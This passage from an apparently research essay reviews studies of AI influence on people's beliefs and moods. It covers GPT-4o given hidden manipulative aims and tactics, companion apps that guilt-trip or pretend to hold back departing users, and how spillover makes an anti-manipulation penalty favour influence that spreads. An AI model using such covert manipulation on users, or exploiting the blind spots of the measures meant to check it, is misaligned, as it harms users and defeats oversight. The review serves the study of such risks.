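A larger experiment measured how far people's beliefs moved and whether language models could predict it. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (March 2026), presented PUPPET, a taxonomy of manipulation and a set of 1,035 conversations. Participants in the United States and Britain each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. After a conversation of five to ten turns with GPT-4o, they rated the statement again.

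The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of six conditions. GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial hidden aim or no hidden aim, and in each case it either used a profile of the participant or kept its advice generic. The harmful aims included selling things, extracting personal data and making people dependent on the assistant. When it had a hidden aim, GPT-4o received three randomly chosen tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity, at every turn and could use one or none.

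Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. The median change was near zero, and the standard deviation was about 22. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a person would move toward the harmful belief. A repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people produced movements of almost the same size.

Shen and colleagues then ran the conversations through four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of belief change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, but their scores couldn't be used to tell whose beliefs had changed a lot.

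Language models did better when asked directly to predict the second rating. Each received the statement, the first rating and the full conversation. In the table, a positive bias means that the model's prediction was too high.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual change | Average absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 points | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 points | +2.8 points |
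| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 points | +2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 points | −0.1 points |

Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, so a rule that predicted no change for anyone would have an average error of the same size. GPT-4o beat this rule by less than 1.5 points, and the other models did about as well or worse. Adding the participants' personalities, values and other personal details improved DeepSeek-V3.1's predictions slightly and barely changed the others'.

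Accuracy also varied with the condition. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 when the agent had a harmful aim and a personal profile, but the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34 when the agent had a beneficial aim and a profile. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies are easier to read. If so, a penalty based on such predictions would be least reliable when the influence is subtle.

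These results bear on unmodelled channels because the predictors received every sentence the agent wrote, so their inputs included framing, which the 2022 model by Carroll and colleagues leaves out. If missing wording were the main obstacle to predicting influence, access to the transcript should have helped a great deal. The predictors' modest accuracy suggests that adding wording to a preference dynamics model wouldn't be enough to make its penalty reliable. This inference needs some care, though, because correlations can be low for reasons unrelated to framing.

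### Reasons for a low correlation

One reason is noise in the ratings. People who rate the same statement twice rarely choose exactly the same number, and no predictor can anticipate these differences. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people who had no conversation with an AI rated their opinions twice, and the two ratings correlated at 0.94. PUPPET had no such group, but we can estimate how much noise would matter. Suppose its ratings had a standard deviation of 28 points, close to that of ratings spread evenly over the scale. If repeated ratings correlated at 0.94, a perfect predictor of real belief change would correlate with the measured change at only 0.90. If they correlated at 0.8, its correlation would be at most 0.61. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 looks fairly good if the limit is 0.61, but poor if it is 0.90.

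People also respond differently to the same words. Suppose a warm description moves people by an extra 5 points on average, half of the participants receive one, and other differences between people have a standard deviation of 22 points. A predictor based only on the exact effect of warmth would have a correlation of just 0.11 with people's responses. Yet it would be ideal for deciding how much to penalise warmth, because the developer mainly needs to know the average effect of changing the wording.

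Other features of the test may have made prediction easier. The predictors had the first rating, and people who start near one end of a scale tend to move toward the middle. If the standard deviation was 28 points both before and after the conversation, the first rating alone would have a correlation of −0.40 with the change. A rule that predicted everyone would move toward the middle could then do about as well as Gemini-2.0-Flash or DeepSeek-V3.1 without using the conversation. Shen and colleagues don't compare the models with such a rule.

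The transcripts also include the participants' replies, and a reply like "I hadn't thought of that, you're right" is a strong hint for the predictor. Ruth's assistant would have to choose its next message before seeing her reply, so a penalty based on a forecast of her reaction could be less accurate than these predictions.

Shen and colleagues compared the detectors' scores with the size of belief change in either direction, whatever the cause. But a neutral assistant can change someone's mind with good information, and attempts at manipulation can fail, so a detector could identify every manipulative sentence correctly and still have a correlation near zero.

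PUPPET is evidence that existing language models can't accurately judge how far a particular person's belief will move, even with access to the full wording of the conversation. It doesn't show how much of the movement came from framing, because the agents could choose their facts as well as their words. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so it also doesn't show whether the changes lasted. A predictor trained on many such conversations might do better than these models, which had no training for the task.

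### Small effects from long exposure

An assistant may not gradually change its users even if short experiments find large effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

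Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations.

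This is the best evidence here against the fear that covert influence builds up into a large effect. But the two kinds of persuasion differed in amount as well as openness. The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when an economic policy came up, which may seldom happen when they want help with recipes or emails. Ruth asks her assistant about books every evening, so it would have far more opportunities. The covert chatbot also followed fixed instructions, whereas an assistant trained on its users' ratings could learn which approaches work. The average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could also come from a shift of 1.7 standard deviations in 2% of users and none in the rest. In simulation, the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target a minority that small.

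Open argument doesn't always persuade people either. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with a chatbot that opposed their view or read a static statement against it. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's position moved substantially toward theirs. Both moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. With three groups of about 89 people, the study had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a difference as large as the 0.36 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues found. It would probably have missed much smaller differences. The topics may also matter, since people hold more firmly to opinions that are part of their identity.

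A developer would struggle to notice an effect as small as the one from covert argument. To detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations four times out of five, a comparison of users with a holdout group would need about 13,600 people in each group. If opinions are as stable as in the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, measuring everyone's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them would reduce that to about 1,600 per group.

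## Experiments on timing and emotional state

People's moods and energy vary over the day. If Ruth is usually rested at nine in the morning and tired at eleven at night, an assistant that chooses when to message her also chooses whether she is rested or tired when she reads it. It can also change her mood, for example by sounding hurt when she says goodnight.

Suppose that a suggestion about gadgets moves Ruth's taste by 1 unit in the morning and by 3 units at night, and that past assistants sent such suggestions equally often at both times. A preference dynamics model that receives only the content of the suggestions learns to predict the average, 2 units, at every hour. If a new assistant sends all its suggestions at night, each one moves her taste by 3 units, but the model still predicts 2, so the penalty is the same as if the assistant had sent them in the morning.

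Whether timing and emotional state matter in practice depends on three claims: that people's state changes what they choose at that moment, that it can change their preferences for longer than the state lasts, and that a system trained for some reward would learn to exploit it. Experiments show that prompts and emotional messages can change what people do in the next few minutes, but provide less evidence about how much the person's state contributes. There is little evidence of lasting change, and no published experiment appears to show a system learning to exploit the moods of real people.

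### Prompts sent or withheld at random

In a micro-randomised trial, a program repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a prompt, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person to a treatment once. Researchers compare what people do shortly after a prompt with what they do when none arrives.

One of the best-known examples is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) describes five points each day, from the morning commute to after dinner, when the app could send a suggestion. The first trial followed 44 adults for six weeks, giving up to 9,240 of these decision points, and counted steps in the 30 minutes after each one. Without a suggestion, people took about 253 steps. A suggestion to walk added 59 steps on average, or 24%, while suggestions to break up long periods of sitting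 had no detectable effect.

The average doesn't show how steeply the effect declined. At the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the count. By day 29, the researchers could no longer detect an effect, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018). People may have grown used to the suggestions or tired of them. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a trial with 93 students, also found a possible increase in steps that shrank with time. A language model could write Ruth a new message every day, but these trials don't show whether that would slow the decline.

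The HeartSteps figures average over the five times of day, so they don't show whether one hour works better than another. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on StayWell, a 60-day text-messaging programme for 373 American adults that also randomised the hour. Each day, it randomly picked one of three time windows between 9 am and 6 pm, and either one of six kinds of advice based on psychotherapy or no advice. Three hours later, it asked people to rate their mood from 1 to 9. None of the six kinds raised mood by more than 0.06 points on average, a very small effect for ratings with a standard deviation of 1.92.

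Advice on mastering skills and on relationships improved mood when it arrived in the morning and the recipient was in poor or fair health. Two other kinds of advice worked less well in the late afternoon. But the researchers tested six kinds of advice against four characteristics, including health and time of day, which makes at least 24 comparisons. About one of these would reach statistical significance by chance. The late-afternoon results, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.040, are only just significant.

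The paper also states in its abstract that afternoon messages were more effective overall, which its analysis doesn't support. People gave mood ratings 0.086 points higher when the day's window fell between 3 and 6 pm, but this was a difference in mood between times of day, not in how well the advice worked. A developer could easily make the same mistake with Ruth if she is more cheerful in the evening, because evening messages will seem to cheer her up.

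Prompts can also increase app use without changing the behaviour they target. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a trial among people with high blood pressure, tailored notifications did not increase short-term activity or reduce salt intake, but people used the app more after receiving them. A company that judged the notifications by app use would consider them successful.

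### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants. Users often say goodbye before leaving, so the app can detect when they are about to go. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. The share was over half in the longest conversations.

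They then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then a script sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". No real user wrote these messages, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". Two coders judged whether each of 200 replies per app was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

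To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a prewritten farewell. Each person received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined using the app, and rated how likely they would be to quit it. The table also shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit, where one reply could use several tactics.

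| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intent to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Pretending to hold the user back by force | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
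| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Pleading that the companion needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that ratio is high mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. People who got the hint wrote 3.4 more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer. Some of that increase can be explained by the fact that they had to reply to hear the rest.

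The researchers attributed the extra messages to curiosity after the hint and to anger after the more forceful replies, not to enjoyment. In 250 conversations where the person answered a manipulative reply, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the companion had pretended to grab them by the arm. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long acquaintance.

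These results are strong evidence that an emotional message can change what people do in the next minute or two. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the experiments varied the wording of a goodbye but sent every reply at the same point in the conversation. A test of timing would also have to send the same message in the middle of a conversation.

Users' later reactions depended on the tactic. Pleading and pretended force greatly increased people's intent to quit and to complain about the app to others. The hint increased neither, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Participants were reacting to an imagined app, so nobody knows how many real users would have left. A participant in the main experiment also posted a screenshot on Reddit unprompted, and others there called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

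Milder versions also occur in ordinary use. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that ended every turn with another question. One companion told a student leaving for school that it wanted to hear that night how his day had gone, which many people would find kind. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies and found that they often missed tactics that resembled normal chatbot manners, such as flattery and politeness. They also argue that existing risk frameworks mainly cover the content of a model's output and so leave out its pacing, framing and emotional tone.

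### The Facebook contagion experiment

Facebook ran the best-known experiment on emotional state in January 2012, when it changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Some people's feeds left out a portion of friends' posts that contained positive words, and other people's feeds left out a portion of those that contained negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

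When people saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of everything they wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06 points. The people who posted wrote about 197 words each that week, so the largest change amounts to about one fewer positive word every five weeks.

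The paper reports standardised effects from 0.001 to 0.02. The 0.001 looks like a misprint, because the t statistic printed beside it is 2.71, and with about 310,000 people that implies an effect of roughly 0.01, which is still tiny. The paper repeats the 0.001 figure when discussing how small effects add up at Facebook's scale.

The measure is a bigger problem than the size, because it assumes that people's words reveal their feelings. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) repeatedly asked young adults how they felt during the day and compared the answers with their Facebook posts. Feelings did not predict the use of emotional words, or the reverse, although human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were tracked feelings better. People may therefore have matched the tone of their feeds without feeling any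 different.

The same doubt applies to some evidence that mood varies over the day. Warren (2019), in *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*, describes a study that found more positive words in morning tweets and concluded that people are happier in the morning. But StayWell's participants, who rated their moods directly, gave slightly higher ratings later in the day.

The experiment also raised ethical concerns because Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as informed consent. Verma wrote for the journal in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

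### Hostile political posts on X

A later field experiment obtained participants' consent and asked them how they felt. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved such posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

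People reported their current feelings in surveys inside the feed and completed another survey the day after the experiment. All figures in the table are differences from the control group on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
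| Warmth toward the other party, a day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |

The changes in warmth lasted at least a day after the experiment, but the final survey found no significant changes in emotion. That survey may have been less sensitive because it asked how often people had felt each emotion over the past week, on a five-point scale. The estimated effects on warmth are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the 2.11-point increase. Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares a two-point change to three years of change in American attitudes, but that comparison reflects how slowly those attitudes change as much as how strong the effect is.

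This experiment gives stronger evidence than Kramer and colleagues had that a feed can change emotions, and it also shows a change in attitude. It doesn't show that one change caused the other, because hostile posts may make people angry and separately give them reasons to dislike the other party. Since the researchers changed which posts people saw, a preference dynamics model with the text of the posts as an input could have learned the effect on warmth without any record of anger. To isolate the effect of emotional state, researchers would have to put people in different moods by some unrelated means, then show them all the same political posts.

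### The emotional tone of chatbots

An assistant's tone alone can change a person's mood without changing their choices. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested eight versions of a chatbot that encouraged people to donate to charity. The versions were optimistic or pessimistic, projected more or less authority, and argued from emotion or reason. These differences changed how people felt, but had no significant effect on whether they donated. People who felt more empathy, closeness and trust did donate more, but this may only mean that generous people warm to chatbots more easily.

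Emotional conversations may have more effect than others on whom people want to talk to next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's, but talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, including those who had asked for a person. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations also shifted preferences toward AI and away from people, but only when the subject was personal.

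The researchers in this experiment measured a preference rather than a mood or a click, so it is the most direct evidence that emotional conversations with an AI can change what people want. It is less clear that emotional state caused the change. Some people may simply have learned from experience that the AI was a better listener than they expected. The experiment also recorded preferences straight after a single conversation, and the longer study varied what people discussed rather than their mood.

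### Would an optimiser learn to use timing and mood?

The full StayWell trial, with 1,121 participants, directly tested whether a system can learn good timing, though for a benign purpose. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts its choices according to their results, chose what kind of advice to send one group and when to send it. A second group received advice at random, and a third received none. Figueroa and colleagues report that depression and anxiety fell among participants overall, but that the three groups didn't differ significantly, so the algorithm had no detectable advantage over random selection.

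One possible reason is that mood ratings are noisy. Suppose that Ruth's ratings vary as much as those in the StayWell sample, and that advice at her best hour raises her mood by half a point more than advice at another hour. The algorithm would need about 118 ratings at each of the two hours for that difference to be twice its standard error. With one message a day, that would take nearly eight months, and StayWell lasted two months. Combining data from many people would help the algorithm find patterns they share, but it wouldn't help it find the hour that is best for Ruth in particular.

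Conversation length is a much clearer signal. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a companion's hint that it had one more thing to say increased the number of further messages by 1.31 standard deviations. With about five people receiving each reply, a difference of that size would be twice its standard error. Training a companion to prolong conversations should therefore produce this tactic quickly if the companion can vary its farewells. A reward for keeping subscribers might discourage pleading, but probably not the hint, which didn't increase people's intent to quit.

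Such a system would also have to recognise a user's state, and current chatbots already respond to it. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, compared conversations with vulnerable users and found that GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika kept asking questions and stayed present. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. The audit does not show whether training for engagement caused these responses.

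The incentive also depends on what a company measures. Reordering hostile posts on X had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, so training a feed on those measures would probably have done little to favor hostile posts over milder political ones. On Facebook, people wrote 3.3% fewer words when the feed withheld positive posts, but only 0.3% fewer when it withheld negative ones. Training a feed to increase posting would therefore more likely have favored friends' positive posts than their negative ones.

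De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companion apps' farewells came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training, so the apps don't establish that optimisers have already found these tactics. Their figures are some evidence against optimisation for longer conversations. The two most common tactics in the apps, pleading and complaining that the user is leaving too soon, were the two least effective in the experiment at keeping people talking. The hint was almost four times as effective as either, but it made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies. A model that had learned how needy characters talk in fiction might produce a similar mix. The apps may also have optimised for something the experiment didn't measure, such as whether users came back the next day.

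## Field evidence on social spillover and effects outside the platform

The records of Ruth's assistant cover only her own sessions, not what she passes on to friends who don't use it or what she does after she closes it. Both can change people's preferences. Spillover to friends also makes the assistant's effects harder to measure, because it reaches the holdout group that a developer would compare users with.

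### Votes gained through friends

The largest experiment on spillover took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*) randomly divided all adult American users who logged in that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a message that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, a button to report having voted, and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 saw the same message without pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked 6.3 million users against public voting records.

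Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder to vote with friends' pictures than among people who saw either the reminder without pictures or no reminder, so the gain seems to have come from the friends' faces rather than from the reminder itself.

To measure spillover, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who had seen the pictures with the friends of people in the control group. For each close friend who had seen them, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. "Close" meant the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on the site, about ten per user. The other 139 or so friends had no detectable effect on voting. The researchers multiplied these effects by the numbers of friends and users to estimate that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends.

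The indirect figure is less certain than the direct one. The researchers estimated what chance alone would produce by repeatedly reassigning the messages at random within the same network. In 95% of these simulations, the effect per close friend fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the observed 0.224 is slightly outside the range. Multiplying this estimate by the number of close friends also multiplies any error about tenfold. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

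Facebook recorded who was friends with whom, but not what friends said to each other in person. Bond and colleagues think it plausible that such conversations account for some of the effect. Voting is a single act that many people already intended to perform. A change in someone's taste in books or how they like to spend weekends might spread less easily than voting, or last longer once it had spread.

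### From an AI system through one person to another

No published field study appears to have measured how an AI assistant changes the preferences of people who don't use it, but several experiments have tested parts of this process. In the most relevant, *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) tested whether an assistant's wording carries over into later conversations between people.

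In the first experiment, 97 people answered five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which a hidden instruction had made either warm and empathetic or formal. Afterwards, each participant discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. People reuse words from any task they have just done, so the researchers also counted how many words each remark shared with the text someone in the other group had seen. The average remark contained 3.00 words from the participant's own assistant and 2.79 from the other version.

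The difference is statistically significant but small. Riedl and colleagues describe it as roughly one additional word in a typical 20-word remark, but the averages differ by only 0.21, or about one word in every five remarks. Still, the task was the same in both groups and only the assistant's style differed, so the effect of framing outlasted the session. The experiment did not measure spillover as defined here, because it recorded the user's speech but not any change in the listener.

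Conversational habits may carry over too. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) suggests that people who talked to a consistently agreeable chatbot copied its style when they later talked to other people. Talking to a chatbot that opposed them didn't make people disagree more with others. An assistant can also affect non-users more directly by drafting messages that users send them.

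The longest chain of transmission comes from an experiment with a game-playing program. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to collect points by moving through a network. People rarely tried the best strategy, which was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were programs that had learned the best strategy. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from.

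In 9 of the 15 populations that began with programs, people in every later generation used the strategy, although only the second generation could learn from the programs directly. In the populations without programs, one person out of 600 discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. This shows that a machine's influence can persist among people who never encountered it. But the players could see who scored highest and earned more by copying the right person. Brinkmann and colleagues treat a recognisable advantage as a condition for such spread. Thrillers have no comparable score, so Ruth's friends would have less reason to copy her.

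These experiments make spillover from assistants plausible but don't measure its size, so they can't supply the weights needed for opinion models that include neighbours.

### How spillover distorts a holdout comparison

Ordinary experiments rely on the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Spillover breaks this assumption. Suppose Ruth's assistant moves its users 10 points toward thrillers, of which 7 come from their own use and 3 from friends who also use it. People in the holdout group don't use the assistant, but their friends do, so they move by 3 points. Comparing the two groups then shows a difference of 7 points instead of the full 10.

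If the anti-manipulation penalty is the square of the measured shift, it is 49 instead of 100. The holdout group's 3-point shift also goes unpenalised, because it counts as background in the comparison.

Such a penalty even favours influence that spreads. Suppose a different version of the assistant also moves its users by 10 points, but toward books that nobody mentions to friends. The holdout group doesn't change, so the comparison shows the full 10 points. If both versions please users equally, a developer who chooses the version with the lower penalty will choose the one that influences more people.

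Making the holdout group smaller doesn't help, because its members would have even more friends who use the assistant. In the Facebook experiment, 98% of users saw the message with pictures, so people in the control group had almost as many friends who had seen it as anyone else did. Comparing turnout between the two groups measures only the direct effect, which was about 60,000 of the estimated 340,000 extra votes, or 18%.

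Spillover can also make the comparison overstate the assistant's effect on its users. If Ruth's enthusiasm put her friends off thrillers, for example, the holdout group would move away from the genre.

### Randomising whole communities

One remedy is to randomise communities instead of individuals, giving the assistant to everyone in some towns, schools or workplaces and to nobody in the others. If friendships stay within communities, users move by 10 points and people in the other communities don't move, so the comparison is correct.

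People usually have some friends in other communities. Suppose that half the communities get the assistant and a fifth of each person's social influence comes from other communities. People in communities with the assistant then move by 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 9.7 points, and people in the others move by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The difference is 9.4 points, which is much closer to the full effect of 10 than the 7 found by randomising individuals.

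The cost is precision. People in the same community resemble each other, so surveying another person from the same town adds less information than surveying someone from a new one. If each community has m participants, the number of people needed is:

number needed when randomising individuals × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group when an experiment randomises individuals. If it randomises communities instead, with 100 people in each, and 5% of the variation in preferences lies between communities (ρ = 0.05), each group needs 5.95 times as many people, or about 2,380 in 24 communities. With 1,000 people per community, each group needs about 20,400 people but still about 20 communities, so recruiting more people in each community does little to reduce the number of communities needed.

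Detecting a shift as small as the one Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert persuasion would take about 81,000 people per group, or 809 communities of 100. Asking everyone about their preferences beforehand would reduce the number needed, but few developers could run such a trial for every new version of an assistant.

A developer can learn more by also varying the share of people who get the assistant within each community. Continuing the example, with all friendships inside the community and spillover proportional to the share of users:

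| Share of the community with the assistant | Shift among users | Shift among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Half | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Nearly all | 10 | 3 |

Users and non-users differ by 7 points in both of the last two rows, so comparing them within communities doesn't reveal the spillover, but comparing non-users across communities does. This design needs a third group of communities. It also needs more data, because spillover among non-users is smaller than the total effect.

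### How one action can keep changing preferences

The other effect missing from the records begins when a person acts on the assistant's advice. Suppose it once advises Ruth to drop her walking group because she has been tired, she does, and its later suggestions are the same as they would have been anyway. Her preferences still keep changing because she sees her friends less, has Saturdays free and gets used to staying in. Leaving a job can also change a person's preferences, through new colleagues, a different income and different hours.

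Suppose her wish to spend evenings and weekends at home is rated from 0 to 10. While she walks with the group, her daily life keeps the rating at 2. Without the group, her daily life moves it toward 8, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each week. The rating reaches 2.6 after one week, 5.9 after ten weeks and 7.6 after half a year. A developer who checked after one week would find a tenth of the eventual change.

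Even a preference dynamics model that receives every word of the assistant's messages would miss this change, because it would make the same prediction for Ruth as for a woman who got the same messages but stayed in her walking group.

Randomisation can still reveal the average change if the developer waits long enough and surveys everyone, including people who have stopped using the assistant. Usage records wouldn't be enough, because the people whose lives have changed most may no longer appear in them.

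This channel matters only if people act on what an assistant tells them and those actions change what they want later. Separate studies provide evidence on each step.

### Whether people act on an AI's advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the main trial on the first step. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

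Another language model rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and people reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the participant raised the reported rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which makes it less likely that they were reporting things they had already planned to do.

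These figures still don't measure how much the AI changed people's behaviour. Participants reported their own actions, and some may have wanted to give the expected answer. All of them talked to an AI, so nobody knows how many would have taken the same steps without one. The 16-point difference between the groups may be partly because people are more motivated to solve a personal problem than to take up a suggestion about a hobby.

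Following the advice brought no clear benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Within both groups, people who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. A filter removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the trial doesn't show what would happen with an assistant trained to exploit its users. Luettgau and colleagues measured mood and well-being rather than preferences, and two or three weeks would be too short to see most of a change like Ruth's.

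The effect can disappear when researchers measure decisions directly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of any winnings they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants considered ChatGPT far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 with ChatGPT, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

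One reason may be that ChatGPT adapted to the person. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers, and it affirmed the person's plan in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for humans. An assistant with its own goal might adapt less. The trial also does not rule out a moderate effect, since the 95% interval for the difference between ChatGPT and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more.

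One consequential action is asking another person for advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. They report that seeking advice from AI can influence people's stated willingness to seek advice from other people. If Ruth consulted her friends less, they would have fewer chances to talk her out of leaving the walking group.

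### Changes that follow time away from a platform

Experiments that pay people to leave Facebook test the second step, because the researchers cause the action and then observe what people want. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The participants spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being.

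After the four weeks, they were free to return to Facebook, but they still used it much less and placed a lower value on access to it. Facebook had shown them nothing during that month, so a model that relied on its records would have had no input for predicting the change. This is the clearest evidence here that an action can change a person's later preferences without any further content from the system. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be a broken habit, the time with friends or the discovery that life without Facebook was bearable.

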